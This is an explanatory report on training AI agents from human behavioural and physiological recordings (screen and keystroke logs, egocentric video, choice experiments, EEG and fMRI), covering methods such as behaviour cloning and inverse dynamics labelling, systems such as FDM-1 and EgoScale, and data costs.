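# Training AI agents on human behavioural and physiological data

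## What behavioural and physiological data are, and why text may not be enough

Behavioural data are records of what people do, such as the keys they press, the path of a cursor or hand, or the option they pick in an experiment. Physiological data are measurements of the body, including brain activity, muscle activity, heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size. Developers use both to train AI agents, which are systems that can take actions, such as operating software or moving a robot's arm, as well as answer questions.

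A finished email is text, but a record of how someone wrote it is behavioural data. That record might show them typing a draft, deleting the second paragraph, checking a date in the calendar and starting again. Most current models learn first from enormous quantities of finished text.

### Predicting the next word, or the next action

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, one token corresponds to about 0.8 English words (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*, 2024). During training, the network repeatedly receives the start of a passage, such as "Attach the receipt to the", and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise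 the probability of the token the writer actually used, here "claim".

The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a single passage, the formula in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) comes down to this:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. To keep the loss low over trillions of tokens, a network has to learn grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

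Nothing in the method requires the tokens to be words. Put what a person had on the screen in place of the passage, and what the person did next in place of the next word:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, such as a screenshot, and each a is an action, such as "click on the amount field" or "type 212". The symbol π stands for the policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the action a person took in the same situation. A policy trained this way copies people's mistakes along with their skill, and a single mistake of its own can lead to a screen that appears in none of the recordings.

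Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining is the first, large stage, which uses broad data. Fine-tuning is a smaller, later stage that adapts the model to particular tasks. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that can serve as the starting point for many tasks.

Reinforcement learning instead works by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. For an expense claim, the reward might be 1 if the accounts system accepts the claim and 0 if it does not. Many tasks cannot be scored automatically in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. To build a text-first agent, developers pretrain a model mainly on text and then use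 reinforcement learning to teach it to operate tools and software. Even such an agent has usually learned from a little human behaviour, because the ratings used in RLHF are records of people's choices.

### Four kinds of data

| Kind | What the recording contains | Device | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on a computer | Screen images, clicks, keystrokes, cursor position | Logging software on the person's machine | Each key or click as it happens; screen images from one per action to about 30 a second |
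| Movements of the body | Positions of hands and limbs, and the objects they touch | Camera on the head or chest; sensor gloves or suits | Video about 30 frames a second; motion sensors often 100 readings or more |
| Choices in experiments | The option picked and the time taken | A web page or laboratory computer | One choice every few seconds |
| Signals from brain and body | Scalp voltage, blood oxygen in the brain, heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size | EEG cap or headphones; MRI scanner; wrist, finger and eye sensors | EEG from about 125 to 1,000 readings a second or more; fMRI one brain image every second or two |

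Computer recordings range from free to fairly expensive. In April 2026, Mercor's advertisement *Remote Digital Workflow Specialist $65/hr* (2026) offered contractors $65 an hour to record their screens while narrating each step aloud. The work included drawing boxes around buttons and menus in screenshots, so the pay covered more than the recording. An employer can also log the computer use of staff it already pays. Meta began doing this in April 2026, and The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported that it halted the programme in June.

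Online tutorials don't need to be recorded specially, but a video shows a screen changing without listing the clicks and keystrokes that changed it. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) recovered these actions with an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the images before and after it. For example, if a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, somebody probably clicked on it. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used a related method to turn 39,000 tutorial videos into about 1.52 million steps, or some 26 billion training tokens, compared with about 8 billion from demonstrations that people had labelled by hand.

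The cheapest source of data on bodily movement is egocentric video, filmed by a camera on a person's head or chest. OpenTrain AI's *Household Task Video Contributor* (2026) offered $13 to $15 per approved hour for chores filmed on a wearable smartphone, and Toloka's *AI Training Specialist (Egocentric Video)* specified at least 30 frames a second. Gloves and motion-capture suits record positions more exactly but cost more. Much of this data is used to train vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take images and an instruction and output movements. These policies usually start from a model trained on text and images.

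Data on choices in experiments are cheap to collect, since online volunteers commonly receive about $10 an hour. But the data are sparse, because an hour yields only a few hundred decisions, such as choices between two gambles, each with a reaction time.

Prices vary most for brain signals. EEG measures voltage at the scalp quickly but coarsely, while fMRI uses a scanner to measure blood oxygen more slowly but in spatial detail. The University of Georgia's imaging laboratory charges $105 for an hour of 256-channel EEG and $525 for an hour of MRI (*Fees*, 2025). The University of Pennsylvania charges $750 for MRI in government-funded studies and $950 in industry-funded ones (*Services and Rates*, 2025). Payments to participants are extra.

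Wearable devices can record this data outside the laboratory. Neurable makes EEG headphones with 12 sensors in the ear pads, each taking 125 readings a second. It has used its equipment to study 43 people over 114 hours of work. In *Recording First-person Experiences to Build a New Type of Foundation Model*, Barcari, Gamez and Grig (2024) built a rig that records what the wearer sees and hears, along with skin conductance, facial expression and 14 channels of EEG. They had tested that the rig worked but had not yet built the foundation model they proposed.

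An error-related potential is a brief EEG response that appears when a person notices a mistake, sometimes before they do anything about it. It is one basis for the claim that brain data contain more information than actions do.

Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, or 108,000 an hour. By that rough measure, a trillion tokens would take about nine million hours of video, which would cost $120 million to $140 million at OpenTrain AI's rates. The same number of hours in Georgia's scanner would cost nearly $5 billion. In *A Stargate for Data*, the essayist willdepue estimates that the AI industry spends roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers. A large laboratory could afford household video on that scale but not brain scans, so anyone who wants to train on brain scans has to show that small amounts are enough.

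### The supply of text

One argument for moving beyond text is that the supply is limited. Developers have improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text. Villalobos and colleagues, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the stock of public human text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected with 80% confidence that models would use all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. This June 2024 estimate is still the one people cite. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* repeats the dates and reports that the leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

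Such forecasts compare growth in the demand for training text with growth in its supply. Training compute, the number of calculations in a training run, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and a fixed compute budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, four times the compute calls for twice the parameters and twice the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) gives growth rates of fourfold a year for pretraining compute and 3% a year for web text. Demand for text therefore doubles every year while supply barely grows, and a developer who starts at 30 trillion tokens needs 300 trillion in a little over three years. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, because small models are cheaper to run, reach that amount sooner.

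An earlier version of this forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Epoch AI moved the date later after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and papers, and that a model can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts 2023 results in which up to about four passes over the same text caused almost no loss of quality, but the gains from further passes shrank quickly.

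Better training methods can get more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. Repeating the data or enlarging the model eventually made the results worse. With much stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising) and several models averaged together, they estimated that they could match the best result of the usual recipe with about a fifth of the data. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the input to further discourage memorising, and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much text. These experiments were small, using about a millionth of the total stock of text. If the fivefold saving held at full scale and demand kept doubling every year, it would delay running out of text by a little over two years.

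Machine-written text is another possible remedy, but Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing it with real text can still speed training five to ten times, and it helps in later stages. Private text is another possible source. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) argues that talk of "peak data" overlooks how much data exists outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues left private data out of their count because legal problems and scattered ownership make large-scale use unlikely. Both obstacles also apply to recordings of people at work.

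The shortage of text seems real, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) already treats it as normal for the largest training runs. It is a reason to look for other training data, but recordings are only one candidate. They are also a small source so far. The 26 billion tokens from *VideoAgentTrek* amount to less than a ten-thousandth of the stock of text. For recordings to matter, models must learn something from each token that they do not learn from text.

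### The steps that nobody writes down

The second argument is that text mostly records the results of work and seldom the steps. Oderinwale observes in *Automation's appetite for human traces* that when people document a process at all, they do it afterwards and incompletely, and that experts struggle to explain what they do even when asked. willdepue calls this missing material the "dark matter of the internet", meaning tacit knowledge and undocumented processes that exist only inside organisations or in people's heads.

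A company's written guide to filing an expense claim might list six steps: open the expense system, start a new claim, enter the amount, choose a cost code, attach the receipt, and submit. Suppose an employee files a claim for a hotel stay while software records her screen. She cannot find the receipt among her downloads, so she searches her email for the hotel's name. The bill is in euros and the form takes pounds, so she opens her card statement and copies the converted figure, £212. The menu has three cost codes for travel. She opens last month's approved claim and copies its code. The form rejects the receipt because the file is too large, and she saves a smaller copy. Just before submitting, she changes £212 to £198.

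The recording contains all of this, none of which is in the guide. It consists of a sequence of screens, each paired with an action, which is the form of data that behaviour cloning needs.

The recording still doesn't show why she changed the number to £198. The hotel had charged £14 for the minibar, which her employer does not pay for, but the screen shows only the number changing. Oderinwale says a recording is useful only if the developer can infer the intent behind an action and the level of detail is sensible, since a decision is hard to find in a log of every keystroke. Developers have been using language to supply the missing intent, so the recordings they value most come with text. Mercor's contractors talk through each step as they record, and the *VideoAgentTrek* pipeline has a model write a short "inner monologue" for every action it extracts.

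It is debatable how much of the missing material needs to be recorded. Oderinwale gives the example of an engineer whose program for tracking apartment listings returns nothing and reports no error, because the website has cut it off for making too many requests. Oderinwale suggests that a model trained only on code would try one fix after another, while a model trained on experts' work could infer that it should slow down, but reports no test of this. An agent that practises on live websites might well learn the same lesson on its own. In the expense claim, the oversized file produces an error message, which an agent can learn from by trial and error. The minibar charge produces no error message. If the system accepts the claim at £212, practice rewards the wrong answer, and the agent needs either a written rule or an example from someone who handled the claim correctly.

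### Replacing text and adding to it

Training on human recordings "rather than text" can mean replacing text, so that a model learns from the start from what people do, or adding recordings to a model that has already learned from text. Song and colleagues did the second when they used tutorial videos to improve existing computer-using agents. To support adding recordings, it is enough to show that a text-trained model does better with them than without them, at a reasonable cost. The case for replacing text requires a model that has never been trained on text to match one that has.

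Five positions follow, and people can hold several of the first four together:

- Agents learn to use computers best from recordings of people's screens, clicks and keystrokes.
- Robots can learn physical skills from recordings of human movement, including ordinary video from head-mounted cameras.
- A model trained on the choices people make in experiments can predict human decisions in new situations, and may help to explain them.
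- Signals from the brain and body carry information useful for training that people's actions do not show.
- Text followed by practice is enough, and human recordings are at most a minor supplement to a text-first agent.

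## The case for learning computer use from recorded screens and keystrokes

Language models improved enormously once developers trained them on text from across the web. Some researchers expect computer-using agents to improve in the same way once they are trained on enough video. Over the past two decades, people have put millions of hours of film editing, live coding and game playthroughs online. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* argues that a general computer agent needs internet-scale video, just as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed internet-scale text.

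Standard Intelligence is a San Francisco company with six staff. It raised $75 million in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026). In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company predicts that its approach will lead to superhuman performance on general computer tasks.

To build such an agent, developers usually start with a model trained on text and images, fine-tune it on screenshots that contractors have annotated, and then build practice environments for particular tasks. Standard Intelligence objects that agents built this way can use only a few seconds of context and have very little data to learn from. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *CUA-Suite*. They count 2 million screenshots in the largest earlier open dataset, equivalent to less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames a second.

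The comparison is a little unfair because a screenshot dataset keeps about one image per action, while most video frames repeat the one before. Two million screenshots can therefore represent far more than 20 hours of work. But screenshots miss what happens between them, such as the path of the cursor or the way a 3D model turns as someone drags it. An agent that has to make continuous movements needs that information.

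### Copying the next action

Behaviour cloning needs recordings in which every moment has an action attached. The loss is the same negative log-probability as before, except that the policy now also sees the person's earlier actions:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Those actions matter because the screen doesn't show everything. Pressing Ctrl+C changes nothing visible, yet it determines what Ctrl+V will paste.

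Suppose six people in ten save a document by pressing Ctrl+S and the other four open the File menu. A policy that gives these actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.51 when the person presses Ctrl+S and 0.92 when the person opens the menu. No other split has a lower average loss. Training therefore pushes the policy towards people's habits, whether or not those are the best way to work.

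The method is attractive because nobody has to define success, and the agent never has to find a solution by luck. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how unlikely that luck can be from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Collecting one wooden log takes 60 attack commands in a row, even for a player already facing a tree. A policy that chose at random between attacking and not attacking would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts. Human players collect logs all the time, so a cloned policy can learn to do it from recordings.

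### Recovering the missing keys and clicks

Ordinary video doesn't include a record of the actions people took. Inverse dynamics models can infer those actions from the frames before and after each one, which is easier than the policy's task of predicting an action from earlier frames alone. If a "K" appears in a text box, somebody almost certainly pressed the K key. To predict the K before it appeared, a policy would have to work out what the person intended to write.

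Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured in *D2E* how much the later frames help. They recorded people playing computer games and used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, or labeller. Without frames from after the action, the labeller identified 39% of key presses correctly, and its predicted mouse movements were almost unrelated to the real ones. Adding frames from the next tenth of a second raised key accuracy to 73% and the correlation for mouse movement to about 0.8.

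OpenAI had already tried the full method on Minecraft in 2022. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and trained a labeller on 1,962 hours of this data. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept 70,000 hours of ordinary play without overlays such as the player's face. The labeller added the actions to this video, and they trained a policy with half a billion parameters to predict them.

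This policy could chop down trees and build crafting tables, which Baker and colleagues found almost impossible to teach by reinforcement learning alone. However, it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. After further training by reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which take a proficient player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Learning from video gave the policy enough skill for reinforcement learning to work, so the experiment supports combining the two methods more than relying on video alone.

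A labeller for Minecraft handles only one program, but in 2025 two projects extended the method to ordinary software. Song and colleagues trained a labeller on about 600,000 pairs of consecutive screens. It picks one of six actions (click, release, scroll, type, wait or move), and separate components predict the position on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid and any typed text. *VideoAgentTrek* used one model to find when each action starts and ends, and a second to identify the action's details.

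*VideoAgentTrek* also tests whether the resulting data help, using OSWorld-Verified, a public benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. An agent fine-tuned only on clean human demonstrations completed 9.3% of the tasks, and one that first trained on the labelled videos completed 15.8%. That is still low compared with the best text-first agent, which had reached 83.4% on OSWorld by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the people in the videos, because the agent also learned from short explanations of each action written by OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger model.

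### How Standard Intelligence built FDM-1

Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1 in February 2026. It followed the same recipe as the Minecraft project, on a far larger scale and for any program that runs on a screen:

1. Train a labeller on 40,000 hours of screen recordings in which contractors' actions are known.
2. Use it to label 11 million hours of video, or about 1,250 years.
3. Train a policy on part of that video to predict the next key press, key release, scroll or mouse movement.

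The financial appeal is obvious. At the $65 an hour Mercor advertised for screen recordings, 40,000 hours would cost $2.6 million and 11 million hours $715 million.

The company trained FDM-1's policy from scratch, with no transfer from a language model, and the policy acts without first writing out any reasoning. But the training data include transcripts, about 1.25 trillion tokens across the whole collection, so FDM-1 is not a clean test of whether an agent can do without text.

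FDM-1's labeller uses masked diffusion, in which a model fills in hidden items over several rounds. During training, the model learns to predict hidden actions from all the frames at once. To label a new video, the program starts with every action hidden. In each round, the model gives probabilities for each remaining gap, and the program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence for the model to use in the next round. After 16 rounds, every gap has a label. Easy cases, such as a letter appearing in an empty box, tend to be labelled first, and their labels help with harder ones, such as whether a sentence was typed or pasted.

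Working in rounds avoids inconsistencies between frames. Suppose a person pressed "t" once, but the video doesn't show clearly whether it was at frame 40 or frame 41. A model that labels each frame separately might give each a 50% chance, and end up with two presses or none. Once the program has fixed the press at frame 40, the next round can rule out frame 41. Standard Intelligence found that typos were extremely common when it used a model that filled in everything at once. One of the developers, nee1r, explained in a Hacker News discussion with ennucore and g413n (2026) that a video can have several correct labellings, so the labeller has to generate one that is consistent.

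**Mouse movements.** A cursor can move any number of pixels between frames, so giving each distance its own token would create too many tokens for the model to learn. FDM-1 splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, scales each to the size of the screen and puts it in one of 49 bins. The bins get exponentially wider as movements get larger, so they record small movements more precisely than large ones.

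For example, a screen 1,920 pixels wide might have one bin for no movement and 24 in each direction, each 1.37 times as wide as the last. A movement of 3 pixels to the right falls in the fourth bin, which runs from about 2.6 to 3.5 pixels and contains no other whole number. A movement of 600 pixels falls in the twenty-first, which runs from about 545 to 746, so the model can't distinguish it from a movement of 700. This imprecision matters less because the policy can correct its aim a thirtieth of a second later. Standard Intelligence also trains the policy to predict where the next click will land, which helps keep the path accurate.

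The Minecraft policy could use only about six seconds of video at a time, which is too short for a task like editing a spreadsheet for an hour. FDM-1's video encoder, a network that compresses frames into tokens, fits 1 hour 40 minutes of video into a million tokens. At 30 frames a second, that is 180,000 frames at about 5.6 tokens each. Standard Intelligence estimates that models built on text and images use a million tokens for one minute of video.

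Screen recordings are hard to compress because the amount of information on screen varies widely, from almost none on a blank desktop to a great deal on a page of small print. The company trained an encoder to predict hidden parts of the video, and tested whether its output kept enough detail to transcribe on-screen text.

At this rate, the full 11 million hours would come to about 6.6 trillion tokens, which is about 250 times the *VideoAgentTrek* data and about 2% of the estimated stock of public text. But most of these tokens describe screens, and the policy learns to predict only the actions, so they are not equivalent to the same number of text tokens.

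### What FDM-1 can do

Standard Intelligence tested whether machine-labelled video is as useful as contractor recordings, using six kinds of task and 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. Machine-labelled video worked better for hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating on-screen controls. The policy improved more slowly at typing and verbal tasks on machine-labelled video than on contractor data, which the company attributes to labelling errors. The contractor results stop early because training soon began to repeat the smaller dataset, so they don't show what a larger set of accurate recordings could do.

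The company also released a demonstration of FDM-1 shaping a gear in the 3D design program Blender, and another of it finding a bug in a mock banking app by exploring as many of the app's states as it can. The Blender clip came from a system that saves the complete state of a computer and starts many attempts from the same point. That is a sensible way to test a model, but a clip of one success doesn't show how many attempts failed.

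The driving test checks whether skills learned on a computer carry over to a very different task. After training on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 steered a car around turns on a San Francisco block by pressing arrow keys in a web interface. The company also measured how accurately FDM-1 predicted whether a driver would press left, right or no key. FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy, well above a version with the same video encoder but no training on internet video, and it improved faster. Random guessing would score 33%, but always answering "no key" could score much higher on a fairly straight road, so the comparison between the two versions is more informative than the 50% itself.

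All of these are Standard Intelligence's own tests, and its announcement includes no score on OSWorld or any other public benchmark. The evidence that internet video can train a policy is reasonably good, since the Minecraft project had already shown it, but there is much weaker evidence that FDM-1 can do office work competently.

### How accurate the labels are

More is known about the errors of open labellers. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes one for Mac recordings, which takes ten screenshots covering about two seconds and lists the actions between them. On 44 hand-checked clips of office work, it scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of reported actions that are correct with the share of real actions found. The labeller nearly always got the direction of a mouse movement right but was less reliable on the distance. It can miss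 or invent actions that leave no trace on the screen and confuse Mac shortcuts with those of other systems.

Labellers do worse on unfamiliar programs. Choi and colleagues' labeller identified between 61% and 86% of key presses in six games it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 48% in *Battlefield 6*, which it had not trained on, and to 28% in *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, which looked less familiar. It also misjudged the scale of mouse movements in *Battlefield 6* by a factor of about three, until the researchers gave it a short sample with the correct actions. An internet-scale collection contains many unfamiliar programs, so a labeller's average accuracy on familiar ones is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the rest.

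### From computer games to robots

Choi and colleagues studied whether recordings of people playing games could help a robot. Games are easy to record and raise fewer privacy problems than office work. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours across 31 games in a month, whereas DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people a year. The researchers then used the labeller to add 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube.

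The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on this data before fine-tuning it on robot tasks. LIBERO tests a simulated robot arm, and CANVAS tests navigation in simulated environments. The success rates were:

| Training on games | LIBERO, all tasks | LIBERO, long tasks | CANVAS | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.2% | 75.3% | 70% |
| 259 hours of human recordings | 96.6% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 80% |
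| The same, plus machine-labelled video (about 1,300 hours in all) | 92.2% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 80% |

The 96.6% came from the 259 hours of human recordings alone, although Choi and colleagues' summary presents it as a result of more than 1,300 hours of data. Adding about four times as much machine-labelled video lowered LIBERO scores but improved navigation by eight percentage points. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation depends more on planning and benefits from variety. The result on a real robot arm is encouraging but small, a difference of three successes with 30 attempts per condition.

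Another team, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026), later reused 223 hours of the human recordings in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*. They trained a different model, already designed for robots, to predict both the player's next actions and the next second of video. Its success rate on LIBERO, measured over 2,000 attempts, rose from 85.9% to 90.55%. Of the 40 tasks, 24 improved, 10 got worse and six stayed the same. On one task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, successes fell from 42 to 24 out of 50 attempts.

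Shan and colleagues' experiment is the nearest thing to an outside check on D2E, and it only partly confirms the original result. More than four-fifths of the gain in Choi and colleagues' experiment came from the long tasks, whereas Shan and colleagues found only a small gain on those and most of their improvement in tasks about spatial arrangement and recognising objects. Their game-trained model also received 12,400 more training updates than the comparison model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the games. They did not run the experiment that would separate the two.

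### Doing without labels

If labels are the weak point, a model could learn directly from the video instead. In August 2026, Induction Labs announced Photon-1, which was pretrained without action labels. It learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame. As gmagazine reports, the company filtered an index of 2 billion public videos down to about 2 million screen recordings, and kept one frame a second after removing redundant ones. This left about 18 years of video, under 2% of the length of Standard Intelligence's collection.

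The idea is that predicting what the screen will show next requires some grasp of what the person is trying to do. If someone has opened an email and clicked "reply", text will probably appear in the box. When the model Photon-1 operates a computer, it predicts the next state of the screen and then outputs an action to reach it. David Li, co-founder of the company behind Photon-1, says in Distractify's *With Photon-1, David Li Is Testing Whether AI Can Learn by Watching* that the aim is to reduce how much people have to prepare for the model.

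Induction Labs still had to fine-tune Photon-1 on just under 35,000 examples of computer use to teach it how to issue actions and follow instructions, and then used reinforcement learning. The company reports that the finished model beat Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with about a twenty-seventh of the pretraining compute. The benchmark is private, though, and Induction Labs estimated Google's compute itself.

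Photon-1 evidently learned something from screen recordings that was useful beyond computer use. After fine-tuning on simulated billiards, it had an average error of 0.47 in predicting the balls' movement, compared with 1.44 for a model of the same design without the video pretraining and 1.15 for a language model.

*Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) describes training an agent on two exercises before it learns whole tasks. The first is inverse dynamics. In the second, the agent receives a screen and an action and predicts the next screen, such as the list that opens after a click on a menu. Researchers usually call this second exercise forward dynamics, but Standard Intelligence calls FDM-1 a "forward dynamics model" even though it predicts actions.

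### Recordings that other researchers can use

Independent tests of these ideas depend on open data, which remain scarce. Choi and colleagues have released their game recordings, along with about 2,300 hours of older ones converted to the same format. Much less is available for office and technical work. p(doom)'s *AGI-CAST* contains more than 600 hours of the group's own researchers at work. The group points out that the digital workforce produces billions of hours of screen activity that nobody records. Some employers have begun to collect it, as Meta did, but they have little reason to share it.

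Recordings of everyday life are even harder to release. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) uses 1,837 hours of phone use by 20 people over four weeks. A model turned 1.9 million screenshots into 360,000 descriptions of the participants' actions. Unlike paid demonstrations, these recordings show what people do when nobody has set them a task. Because the recordings also show nearly everything on the participants' phones, the researchers needed approval from an ethics board and kept the work on secure servers.

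Nayak and colleagues' own dataset is the closest to what is needed to test Standard Intelligence's argument. They recorded experts carrying out about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs, producing 55 hours of video at 30 frames a second, with every click and keystroke logged to the millisecond. Researchers could train one agent on the full recordings and another on screenshots extracted from them, then see whether continuous video makes a difference. Nayak and colleagues propose this comparison but have not run it. It would not test the value of long context, because the tasks last about 20 seconds on average.

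## The case for teaching robots from recordings of human movement

An agent that learns computer use from recordings of people presses the same keys they did. A robot can't copy people so directly, because its arms and hands differ from theirs. Recordings of robots would avoid this problem, but there are very few of them.

### Why robots have nothing like web text

Developers trained language models on text that people had already put online for their own reasons. There is no similar record of people's hand movements. Many online videos show hands, but *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang et al., 2025) points out that these videos lack the precise movement labels a robot needs to learn to handle objects skilfully.

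Most robot data come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while software logs the camera images and the robot's movements. Every hour of data requires a working robot, an operator and a prepared scene. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of even a cheap teleoperation station at about $20,000. The AgiBot World project used 100 robots to collect just under 3,000 hours of data, and all public robot data add up to roughly 20,000 hours. Teleoperation is also slow. In the *HumanScale* data, 100 hours of teleoperation contained about 8,000 separate movement sequences, compared with about 45,000 in 100 hours of human video.

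Recording egocentric video requires only a camera and a person doing something with their hands. The camera records roughly what one on a robot's head would, and people can wear it in kitchens, workshops and shops where nobody would install a robot. Bystanders may end up in the footage, though. One public collection, Egocentric-100K, has about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 workers.

Hoque and colleagues at Apple recorded 829 hours of egocentric video with the company's Vision Pro headset, which tracks 25 joints in each hand. The recordings contain 338,000 demonstrations of 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. The researchers call egocentric video "passively scalable" because people might one day produce it just by wearing smart glasses. People made these recordings deliberately, however, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes.

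Cheap footage also needs a lot of filtering. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with about 18,000 hours of raw video and kept about 1,850.

### From a human hand to a robot hand

Many robots have only a gripper that opens and closes. More advanced robot hands have fingers, but the number of joints, finger lengths and range of movement still differ from a person's. Robot hands also look different from human hands on camera. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes workarounds researchers have tried, including using a generative model to turn the human hands in a video into robot hands.

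Retargeting deals with the difference in movement by converting the positions of points on a human hand into joint angles for a particular robot hand. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or joint movements that the robot can control separately. Its software first estimates how the camera moved and where 21 points on each human hand were in every frame, then treats the wrist and the fingers differently.

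For the wrist, it calculates the movement since the start of a short sequence, after removing the movement of the camera. Otherwise, a person who turned their head would appear to have moved their arm. For the fingers, it searches for the robot joint angles that best match the human hand:

choose θ to minimise Σ wₖ × Eₖ(f(θ), h), keeping every joint within its limits

Here h is the set of points on the human hand, θ is the robot's 22 joint angles, and f(θ) is where those angles would put the robot's fingers. Each E measures one kind of mismatch, and its weight w sets how much that mismatch counts. The search starts from the previous frame's solution, and a filter then smooths out jitter.

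Using several measures of mismatch between the robot's hand and the person's helps to preserve the purpose of a grip. For example, if a person pinches a card between thumb and forefinger, a robot with shorter fingers that copied the person's joint angles exactly could leave a gap and drop the card. Penalising that gap can make the robot's fingertips meet, even if its knuckles bend more than the person's did.

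The result is still only as good as the hand tracking. Even the Vision Pro makes mistakes when the hands move very fast or when something hides the fingers, such as a towel being folded.

### What 20,854 hours of video did for a robot

EgoScale, published by NVIDIA and two universities in February 2026, is a large test of this approach. Zheng and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video with retargeted hand movements. Most of the video came from everyday settings such as homes, flower shops and electronics repair shops, and 829 hours came from EgoDex, a dataset with more accurate tracking.

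They followed this with a much shorter stage, which they call mid-training, using about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of teleoperated robot data, covering 344 tabletop tasks. The people wore motion-capture gloves and had cameras in the same positions as the robot's, so the two sets of recordings matched closely. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model on robot demonstrations of each test task, usually 100 of them. The five tasks were rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe.

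To measure the effect of scale, they pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They then tested how well each predicted human wrist and hand movements in new videos. The loss, here the average squared error, followed a log-linear relation:

loss = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours. That can't be right, because the loss would become negative above about 3,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. The formula gives sensible values if D is in thousands of hours. In either unit, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.002. The table shows what each doubling would cost at the $13 to $15 an hour that OpenTrain AI offered for household video.

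| Hours of video | Loss from the formula | Extra hours since the previous row | Cost of the extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 0.0219 | 1,000 | $13,000–$15,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.0198 | 2,000 | $26,000–$30,000 |
| 8,000 | 0.0178 | 4,000 | $52,000–$60,000 |
| 16,000 | 0.0157 | 8,000 | $104,000–$120,000 |

Each further improvement of the same size costs twice as much as the last, but these are still small sums for a large company. The formula fits the five models' results almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The trend has to flatten eventually, because the formula would reach zero error at about three million hours.

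More training video improved robots' performance as well as predictions of people's movements. After fine-tuning without the mid-training stage, the average task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, or by nearly 0.1 per doubling. The score gives partial credit, so a robot that picks up the tongs but never reaches the fruit scores 0.4.

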